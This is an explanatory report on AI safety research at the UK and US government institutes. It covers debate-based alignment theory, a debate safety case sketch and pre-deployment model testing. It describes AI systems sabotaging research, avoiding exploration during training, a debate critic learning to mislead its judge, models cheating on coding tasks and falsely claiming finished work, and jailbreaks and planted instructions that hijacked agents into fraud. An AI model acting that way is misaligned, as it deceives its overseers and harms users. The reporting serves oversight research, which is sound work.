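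He distinguished between institute work that is valuable because a government does it, such as advising ministers or testing unreleased models, and work that is valuable because the institute is an independent organisation with talented researchers. A well-funded nonprofit might have done the second kind just as well. Irving's alignment research is mostly of that kind, so it was a gain for the field but not a strong argument for working in government.

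### His departure and the vacancy

Irving said he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. His account contains no sign of a dispute. He felt that friction with the rest of the government had in many ways decreased, because good results had earned the institute more freedom. His departure was therefore quite different from Krueger's, and the return to independent research is not evidence that the government post had failed.

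The institute does not appear to have appointed another chief scientist by the end of November 2026. Its *Careers* page lists Irving as its former chief scientist without naming a replacement. In June the institute had advertised for a chief research officer to lead it alongside the director and take charge of its technical vision. The institute asked for candidates with a substantial record of original research and offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year, according to its *Chief Research Officer* advert. The job overlaps with Irving's but carries more formal authority, and the institute did not describe it as a replacement for his.

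Several other leaders left their posts at about the same time. The AI Security Institute's *About* page listed five leaders in mid-2026: the interim director Adam Beaumont, Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Hogarth. Beaumont returned to GCHQ that summer, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

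Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who became chief strategy officer in August, seems to have kept some of the responsibility for research. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he had previously set the institute's research strategy and led its technical teams. In late November he and de Zoete wrote to the prime minister as the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnikell provides continuity, but his career has been in government administration and, unlike Irving, he hasn't led an alignment research group.

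The institute still has technical leaders, since Summerfield and the leads of individual teams remain and Irving agreed to stay on as an adviser. But the shortage of senior people he described in 2024 had evidently continued. He had urged experienced research directors to apply for his job, and the AI Security Institute was still inviting interest from potential research directors on a jobs page that autumn.

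### Debate at DeepMind after Irving

It is unclear who formally took over the Scalable Alignment Team. The best evidence about who continued its oversight work is a large study of debate that Google DeepMind published in July 2024, about seven months after Irving left. The study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024), had 11 authors, all at DeepMind, and Irving was not among them. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel were joint first authors. Rohin Shah was listed last, where machine learning papers usually put a senior researcher. Another author, Jonah Brown-Cohen, had already led theoretical work on debate.

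Some of the planning may have begun under Irving. The main experiments probably came later, because the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google introduced in 2024, and based their set-up on another team's study from that year.

The study tested whether debate helps a weaker judge choose the right answer. Most earlier experiments had used one reading task, in which the debaters could see an article and the judge could not. That is an artificial kind of weakness, since a real supervisor may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, only three of which hid an article from the judge. They used 128 questions per task, each with one right and one wrong answer, and made about five million calls to AI models.

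Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases in the main experiments. Four models acted as judges, ranging from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate situations where people giving feedback can't tell good answers from bad ones. They also measured how well the judge did without help.

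| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Debate and consultancy, with sides assigned | Judges were more accurate with debate on every task |
| Debate and an unaided judge, with an article hidden from the judge | Debate helped, but judges did better still when they could read the article |
| Debate and an unaided judge, with nothing hidden | Debate had a small advantage or none when the judge was weaker than the debaters, but not too weak |
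| A consultant that chose its own answer | Judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong |
| A debater that chose its own answer | Judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, and slightly worse at accepting right ones |
| Stronger and weaker debaters | Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges on a range of tasks |

Debate beat consultancy, but a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. The comparison with an unaided judge is more important. On the tasks closest to debate's intended use, where the judge had all the information but less ability than the debaters, debate helped little or not at all.

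The results for AIs that chose their own side are more encouraging. Training a model to please a judge who finds its right and wrong answers equally convincing could reinforce the model's mistakes. The judge caught more errors when an opponent pointed them out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who ask a chatbot a question and then decide whether to believe the answer are in much the same position as the judge of a consultant.

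This study did not fully test Irving's proposal, because the theory of debate applies to AIs trained to win debates in front of the judge, and the models in the study had only received instructions to argue. The judges had no special training either. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training had prepared them to answer questions directly but not to weigh two opposing arguments. They remained optimistic about debate and proposed training both debaters and judges next.

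DeepMind continued its work on debate after Irving left, with a substantial team. The work broadened from theory and a single kind of reading test to testing whether debate works in practice on many kinds of problem. His absence might still have hurt the project, for example by weakening its experiments or delaying the training of debaters, but a single study can't show how quickly the work would have gone with him.

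After the move, Irving no longer directed a team at Google DeepMind, but he could still contribute to some of the research he had worked on there. His former colleague Brown-Cohen continued to work with him on the theory of debate, and the AI Security Institute later expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement.

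## The UK institute's alignment team and what became of it

Irving and Brown-Cohen's work on debate became central to a new alignment team at the UK institute. The team published theory, identified its weaknesses and paid outside researchers to work on them. The team is the best test so far of whether a government body can itself lead alignment research. About a year after the team published its agenda, several of its leading members left to continue the work at a nonprofit.

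### The team and its agenda

The institute had formed the team by May 2025. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the team who also had a post at New York University, described its plans in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. He called it a new team that would both write safety cases and fund research. Benjamin Hilton, a former official at the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, was head of alignment. Irving led the research, according to a 2025 job advert from UK AISI. Marie Buhl, who had worked on the institute's earlier safety cases, and Alex Holness-Tofts were also members.

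UK AISI published the team's research agenda that May. The team planned to take a promising alignment method and sketch the safety case a developer would need in order to rely on it. Wherever the sketch lacked evidence, the team would try to turn the gap into a well-defined problem in an established field, such as theoretical computer science. It would then fund specialists in that field who had never worked on alignment. The team thought researchers had already identified enough problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

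The team began with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide the information people needed to judge its safety. It wanted what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce the desired behaviour given enough data, training time and computing capacity. Such a proof would be stronger than tests on today's models, which might not apply to more capable ones, and more achievable than a complete proof about a particular neural network. The team admitted that it was far from having a safety case of this kind.

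The agenda relied heavily on debate, but much of it could be useful even if debate failed. One reader who did not expect debate to work replied that many of the smaller problems would still be worth solving.

### Debate and hidden flaws

Debate trains two systems by rewarding the one that wins over the judge at the other's expense, which should push both towards the truth if false claims are harder to defend. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer. Suppose one system writes a large program and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. The first system defends the function step by step, and the dispute narrows until it concerns only which version of a software library the company uses, which a person can check in a minute.

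Because of this narrowing, six rounds can cover a million small claims if each claim breaks into ten smaller ones, though a single debate examines only one path through them. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that a judge could use debate to settle problems far beyond their own ability, assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which real systems don't.

A dishonest debater can hide a flaw among many plausible steps so that neither side can find it with limited computing power. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The standard example concerns prime numbers.

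The first debater, Alice, claims that 323 is prime. If she is wrong, 323 must have a factor between 2 and 17, because its square root is just under 18. She divides the numbers from 2 to 17 into four ranges (2 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 13 and 14 to 17) and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

Bob, her opponent, can show that she is wrong without knowing where. If 323 were prime, dividing 2³²² by 323 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 157. So 323 must have a factor in one of the ranges, but the calculation doesn't show which. Bob has to pick one range to debate. If he picks the last, the debate soon reaches 17, which divides 323 exactly, and he wins. If he picks any other, he loses because Alice is right about that range.

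Bob could try all 16 candidates here. For a suitable number several hundred digits long, a similar quick test would still work, but finding a factor would take impossibly long. Much internet encryption relies on this difficulty. Alice might not know the factor either. She has turned an easy question into a set of impossible ones, so an honest Bob will almost always lose.

Training on such debates could reward arguments for being impossible to refute rather than true. The problem had also appeared naturally in earlier experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind had already found one way around it, which was to make Alice write out her entire argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every piece of code works, and debate would lose most of its efficiency.

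### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives his own probability for each possible answer. The more probability he gives to Alice's answer, the larger her expected opening reward.
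2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down in turn. If Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she predicted, she gains points and he loses the same number. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
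4. When the claims are small enough, a human judge decides one of them, and the rules compare the judgement with Bob's last estimate.

In the example of 323, Bob can give each range a probability of 3/4 of containing no factor, and add that exactly one range contains one. This agrees with what he knows. Alice can't tell which range contains the factor, so suppose she picks one at random and claims that Bob's estimate is too low. Three times in four she is right and gains 1/4 of a point, and one time in four she loses 3/4 of a point, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets no opening reward, because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero, so she would have done better to admit that 323 is not prime.

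Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar, general result. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't distinguish from the truth well enough to profit on average. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the extra is limited if each round has only a few subclaims. Each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on his computation by about eight.

The rules must also let an honest Alice win, which requires her argument to be stable. Suppose the number is 317, which is prime. A dishonest Bob could give each range a probability of 3/4 and insist that one of them contains a factor. He would be completely wrong about 317 but only a quarter wrong about each range. With a hundred ranges, he would be only a hundredth wrong about each, and Alice would gain very little by exposing him.

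An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A chain of twelve steps that must all hold has a ρ of 12. An argument that a drug works because eight of twelve studies found that it does has a ρ of only 4, since at least two of the eight must be wrong before the majority disappears. If each subclaim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chain's conclusion has at most a 24% chance of being wrong, and the drug argument's conclusion at most 8%.

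The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses more when Alice exposes a lie late than he gained from it earlier. An honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points in a debate with d levels. A small ρ also reduces the number of attempts needed in training. With five levels and twelve subclaims in each, a simpler form of debate might need around 250,000 attempts to expose a hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4 would need about 1,000 to give a useful signal.

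The result requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, that she has at least one stable way of making her case, and that the human judgements are right. If her argument is unstable, the rules reject it even if it is true, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are a weak spot, because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such steps to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

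The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Real training might never find him. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one could be wrong. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter in practice are stable.

The June 2025 version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The central result of the team's agenda was therefore unsound as stated for about a year. But the repair also supports the team's strategy of publishing well-defined problems to attract theorists from outside the field.

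### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove, beyond even a perfect theorem about debate, to show that a particular AI system was safe. Earlier sketches had mostly argued that a system was too weak to do harm or that its developer could contain it. This was the first detailed sketch to argue that a system could do great harm but would not, and the first to use theory about training as its main evidence.

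The sketch imagines an AI company using a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people one or two weeks, and it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The company trains it through debate and has to defend four claims:

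1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

To support the claim about training, the developer would need a proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power, and signs that further training no longer improves them. It would also have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain moves so that training never reinforces them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that would teach people something inconvenient to it. Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to look for this, such as continuing to train Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If her score barely falls, she was probably already playing as well as she could. But they don't know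 how to get a reliable guarantee, which they call a major gap.

The claim about correct answers is hard to check because debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the real debate with an ideal one, impractical to run, that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and consults a human judge each time. The developer would have to show that the real debate reaches nearly the same verdicts, which prover-estimator debate is meant to help show, and that the ideal debate's verdicts are mostly true.

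Some of those verdicts could be false. A debater might use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the argument fails. Some older forms of debate catch this through cross-examination, but prover-estimator debate does not. Experienced researchers also know things that they can't easily defend step by step. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out, but their shared biases will not. Buhl and colleagues expected reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

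The developer would continue training the system while it was in use to keep its error rate low. The developer would use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and would update the system regularly, so the system would have the same incentive to be honest as before. This works only if the system can't do something disastrous between updates.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is deliberate and as harmful as possible. They then compare the number of errors with the number that sabotage would require. If a system takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of one in 1,000, it will make about one error on average, which is not enough if successful sabotage takes 20. Resetting the datacentre should prevent errors from adding up over several sessions. But copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, since each could predict what the others would do. The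 sketch also omits detailed arguments about the risks of malicious code in the system's output and of the system escaping from the datacentre.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with existing techniques. It would be even weaker for the most dangerous systems, where a single error could be catastrophic and the last two claims would fail. The sketch was more successful as a guide to research. It became the basis of the alignment part of the institute's agenda and showed that even a complete theory of debate would not solve exploration hacking or human bias.

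Its list of missing evidence included whether training on debates works in practice. Kenton and colleagues' DeepMind study could not answer this because its models were instructed to argue rather than trained to. In 2026, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, which appears among Pfau's posts, described an early attempt at such training. One copy of a mid-sized model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another copy criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, they improved more with a critic than without one, but less than when the researchers trained the model directly on the right answers.

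The critic also learned to mislead the judge. It criticised solutions in harsh, emotive language whether they were right or wrong. In a longer version of the game, it agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The researchers attributed this to the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. The experiment did not test prover-estimator debate, which should discourage this behaviour because an estimator tends to lose points for giving low probabilities to true claims. The results came from a single set of training runs.

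Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat a single AI adviser on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge's ability was above a certain level.

### Why automating alignment research is hard

By 2026 many researchers hoped that AI systems would soon do most alignment research. Under one plan, people first establish that today's system is not secretly working against them. That system then helps to show that the next one is safe, and so on, with people handing over more of the work at each step. Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and Pfau (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could go badly wrong even if none of the systems ever sabotages the research.

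They are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly. An important one is deciding how much an experiment on a weak, safe model reveals about a powerful one. Developers can't put the powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, which people sometimes misinterpret. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct such a mistake, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

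Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in people's work. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that lets the model recognize it is being tested. There may also be far more research to review, and some of it may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

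Even research without errors could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the view that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, the probability that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption and the 10% is the chance that it is false, the probability is still 10%. AI systems doing research are especially likely to share such assumptions if they were trained the same way.

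Debate does not yet solve this problem, a serious limitation that the team identified in its own favoured method. Debate breaks an argument into parts that fit together logically, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows.

The argument is persuasive but mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite examples of models cheating on impossible coding tasks and falsely claiming to have finished work, but they accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. They did not measure whether AI-written alignment research contains more hidden mistakes than human research. They suggest ways to test this, such as giving an AI the records of a finished project that it has never seen and comparing its continuation with what the researchers did.

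Later progress fits their distinction between what people can and can't measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems working on ten known failures for which researchers already had tests. It cites Bowkis and colleagues in a warning that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### The Alignment Project

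The team also wanted outside researchers to work on the problems it had identified. Its fund for them, the Alignment Project, started with more than £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, plus £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Its partners included Anthropic, the Canadian AI safety institute, ARIA and several research funders. The UK government announced at the launch in July 2025 that the project's expert advisers included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

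By 20 February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Irving and his cofounders later said the fund was £30 million.

OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the £27 million. According to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's $7.5 million pays for more of the projects that the institute had already reviewed, and OpenAI has no influence over the selection. The supported subjects range from computational complexity to economics and cognitive science. OpenAI also acknowledged that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful alignment research, which was why Irving changed his mind about where such work belongs.

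The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results. But attracting companies, charities and another government to a single programme was an achievement, and the institute's official standing probably helped. The programme may not continue. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect a second round of applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely this year and expects to offer other academic grants instead. The departure of people who had run the fund may have contributed to this change.

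### From the institute to Resolution

In June 2026 members of the team joined with Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, to found an organisation called Sequent. Clark reported the launch in *Import AI 461* in mid-June. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed the organisation Resolution because they learned that a friend's startup was already called Sequent.

Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts were the founders from the institute, and other members of its alignment team joined them. Four founders came from Timaeus, including its head of research, Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study why training leads a network to one solution rather than another. The theory could help with a problem the debate safety case left open. Debate may have a safe equilibrium, a point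 at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy, but this helps only if training reaches it.

Resolution aims to find principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well in situations people can't control. Its founders think AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear, using methods that work but can fail in ways nobody can predict. They plan to pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once, any of which could fail, and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Research directors will report to Irving and have considerable freedom to choose their work and staff.

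The founders are also investing heavily in automated research, although Irving and Pfau had warned about it a month earlier. The founders cite those warnings and are not confident that automation will succeed in time, but they argue that theory makes automation safer because a false result has to get past both a mathematical argument and an experiment.

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation recruits and how much computing power it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation, the whole grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

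The founders say they didn't join an AI company partly because they want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only evidence that alignment is very difficult, and they think that is easier from outside. They also believe that research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would push them toward the same ones.

They give no comparable explanation for leaving government. Irving's personal reasons for moving to California partly explain the timing. Another reason may be that the planned team, with up to 80 people, a very large computing budget, high pay and freedom to choose its own subjects, would be difficult to build inside a government department. But leaving also made access to models less certain. The institute could test some models before their release, whereas Resolution expects that it may need expensive security before companies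 will share their most advanced systems, and that some may be unable to share them even then.

### What the institute kept

Before the departures, the AI Security Institute was recruiting for separate alignment, control and safeguards teams. Control research studies how to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Neither the control work nor the safeguards work depended on the debate agenda.

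The institute has also had an alignment red team, which looks for signs that models behave in ways their developers did not intend. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* lists Robert Kirk as the team's acting lead. Another member, Alexandra Souly, has helped test the alignment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This work benefits directly from the institute's relationships with developers, so the case for keeping it in government is stronger than it is for research on debate.

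It is unclear how much of the original alignment team remains. Neither Hilton nor Buhl is among Resolution's founders, but the founders did not name everyone who moved with them. The institute lost at least the person who had set the team's direction and two of the researchers who had worked on it with him. The institute can still find out whether a model is misaligned, but much of the research on how to train an aligned one has moved to Resolution. Other researchers can still use the theory, the safety case sketch and the list of open problems, because the team had published them.

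## Paul Christiano at the US institute

Christiano's official duties at the US institute did not include alignment research, whereas Irving returned to it while still in government. The Commerce Department hired Christiano to test models for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping to attack computer networks. He gave up leading a theoretical research group to do this, so whether the move was worthwhile depends mainly on how useful the tests were and how much he contributed to them.

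### From training methods to testing

Christiano is best known for helping develop RLHF, which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and then founded ARC.

Christiano's theoretical work at ARC would not have made him an obvious choice for a testing job, but he had also started a project there to evaluate frontier models independently of the companies that built them. The project became a separate organisation under Beth Barnes and is now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The US institute was about to attempt similar evaluations inside government.

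Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced Paul Christiano's appointment in April 2024, along with those of four other leaders. Christiano was the only one of the five whose job was to test models. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the other four jobs as covering strategy, operations, civil society and international work. Elizabeth Kelly was already the institute's director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer.

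This kind of testing overlaps only partly with alignment research, because a model that writes a working cyberattack on request may be doing what its user wants, and a model too weak to write one could still deceive its developers about other things.

### The dispute over the appointment

In March 2024, before the department had announced anything, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. It cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, one of whom said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

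The main objection was to his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Some staff feared that these links would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement also thought that its concern with a future AI catastrophe distracted from present problems such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity.

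In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already criticised NIST for planning research grants connected to the new institute without announcing a competition. They worried about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. An appointment that seemed to come from above, without the usual process, would have raised similar concerns.

Christiano's forecasts also drew criticism. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" because he had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* repeated a complaint from the news site Ars Technica that the appointment might encourage unscientific thinking, since many critics regard such predictions as speculation.

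The 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes count as doom. In 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover, only one such outcome, at very roughly 20 to 30%. NIST's scientists cannot check either number by their usual methods, and they would have had good reason to object if he had wanted to publish one in the agency's name. But his job was to run tests whose results other people could check.

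Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the specific tasks the president's executive order had given NIST, which included work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also thought that people should celebrate quick hiring, because the order set tight deadlines. "Extremely qualified" was generous, since Christiano's background is in mathematics and computer science. His relevant experience was in testing AI systems, and the institute would need other experts to judge what the systems' answers meant for biology or weapons.

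Kaushik also had some sympathy for the staff. NIST's reputation depends on careful, well-grounded measurement, and he said testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". If leading scientists really were going to quit, he hoped Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider.

She went ahead with the appointment, and nobody appears to have confirmed publicly that anyone resigned over it. The threats may have been real, but two anonymous sources could not show how many people had made them or how seriously. NIST therefore probably lost some goodwill at first over Christiano's appointment, but there is no good evidence that any scientists left because of it.

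### Access to unreleased models

In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements were the first of their kind and also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

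This access was probably the most valuable thing the institute gained that year. Without it, the institute could have tested models only after their public release, when problems would be harder for developers to fix.

That November, the two institutes published their first joint test of a new model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had examined before its release in October. The US testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Most of them worked, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, routinely got past the safeguards. These results were useful mainly as confirmation, since earlier research had found the same weakness in other models.

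The US and UK institutes also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore's institute that autumn. They used some benchmarks that were probably too easy to reveal much because, as NIST explained, the aim was to learn how to run a test together.

### The test of o1

The fullest record of the institute's early work is a technical report on OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with the UK institute (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release on 5 December 2024 and published the results on 18 December.

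For the hacking test, the US institute used 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. These were "capture the flag" exercises like the ones in the UK institute's safety case template. The testers gave the model a description of the task and a set of software tools. The model chose a command, a program ran it on an isolated virtual computer, and the model saw the result before choosing again. An attempt failed if the model did not find the hidden flag within 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once, because a real attacker can also keep trying until something works.

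o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, and the best comparison models solved 14. With so few challenges, the standard error on o1's score of 45% was 8 percentage points, so chance might explain some of the difference. The results for individual challenges are more convincing. o1 solved everything that any of the four comparison models could solve, plus three cryptography challenges that defeated all of them. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

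The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Expert reviewers rated their difficulty. An "apprentice" challenge, for example, required the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, public competition challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
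| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (0% is no improvement, 100% the best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning tasks | UK | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in one summary, but the detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%. By either figure, o1 did no better on these challenges than a model that people could already use.

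Only the US institute published its biology results. It asked o1 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared the model's answers with those of PhD-level experts. The model did worse than the experts at interpreting figures and correcting laboratory procedures, and about as well at reading tables. When the testers gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it came close to the experts on questions about those sequences.

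The testers then checked whether the multiple-choice format had made the questions too easy. They rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the models had to supply their own answers, and scores generally fell. This suggests that the models had sometimes found the right option by eliminating wrong ones. But many of o1's new errors were tiny, such as giving the length of a piece of DNA as 380 units when the answer was 379, so the lower scores may have understated its ability.

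US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe to release. They had only a short time with the model, and the version they tested had trouble using tools. They had also spent far less on running it than a person would have cost, so more attempts or better software might have raised its scores. They did not report any change that OpenAI had made because of the test.

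The work used published procedures, error bars and comparisons with human experts, the sort of methods that NIST's critics had wanted from the agency. It did not depend on anyone's forecast of catastrophe.

Government also gave the testers help that an outside group would struggle to get. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking attempts and assessed how realistic the challenges were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied experts for the biology tests. This help is the best argument for having done the work inside government rather than at an organisation such as METR.

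The scores soon went out of date. By spring 2026, the institute was using 285 difficult hacking challenges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them.

### Guidance on misuse

The institute also wrote guidance for developers on preventing people from using their models to cause serious harm. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a longer one in January 2025, five days before the change of administration. More than 70 experts commented between the two drafts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

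The second draft added appendices on evaluating models and on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the additional harm that a model makes possible. If someone can already get the same instructions from a search engine or an older model, a new model that repeats them adds little risk. The comparison models in the o1 test similarly showed how much the new model added to what was already available.

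The draft also included more about models that anyone can download, which developers can't withdraw after release. The institute wanted developers to apply the guidance in proportion to the risk and continued to support the responsible release of open models.

The guidance was voluntary, so its value depended on whether developers used it. It could still influence them by giving companies and their critics a common description of good practice. There is no clear evidence of how much it changed any developer's practices.

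### Evaluations under the Trump administration

The institute came close to losing much of its staff in early 2025. Most of its employees were still on probation, so reports of job cuts across the federal government worried its supporters, and Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts could be fatal. The institute survived, and Christiano stayed as technical lead after it became CAISI that June.

The centre's work changed direction after the president instructed it, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the DeepSeek models on almost all of them. The largest differences were in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.

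In one security test, the centre hid malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on, to see whether the agent would abandon its task and follow them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

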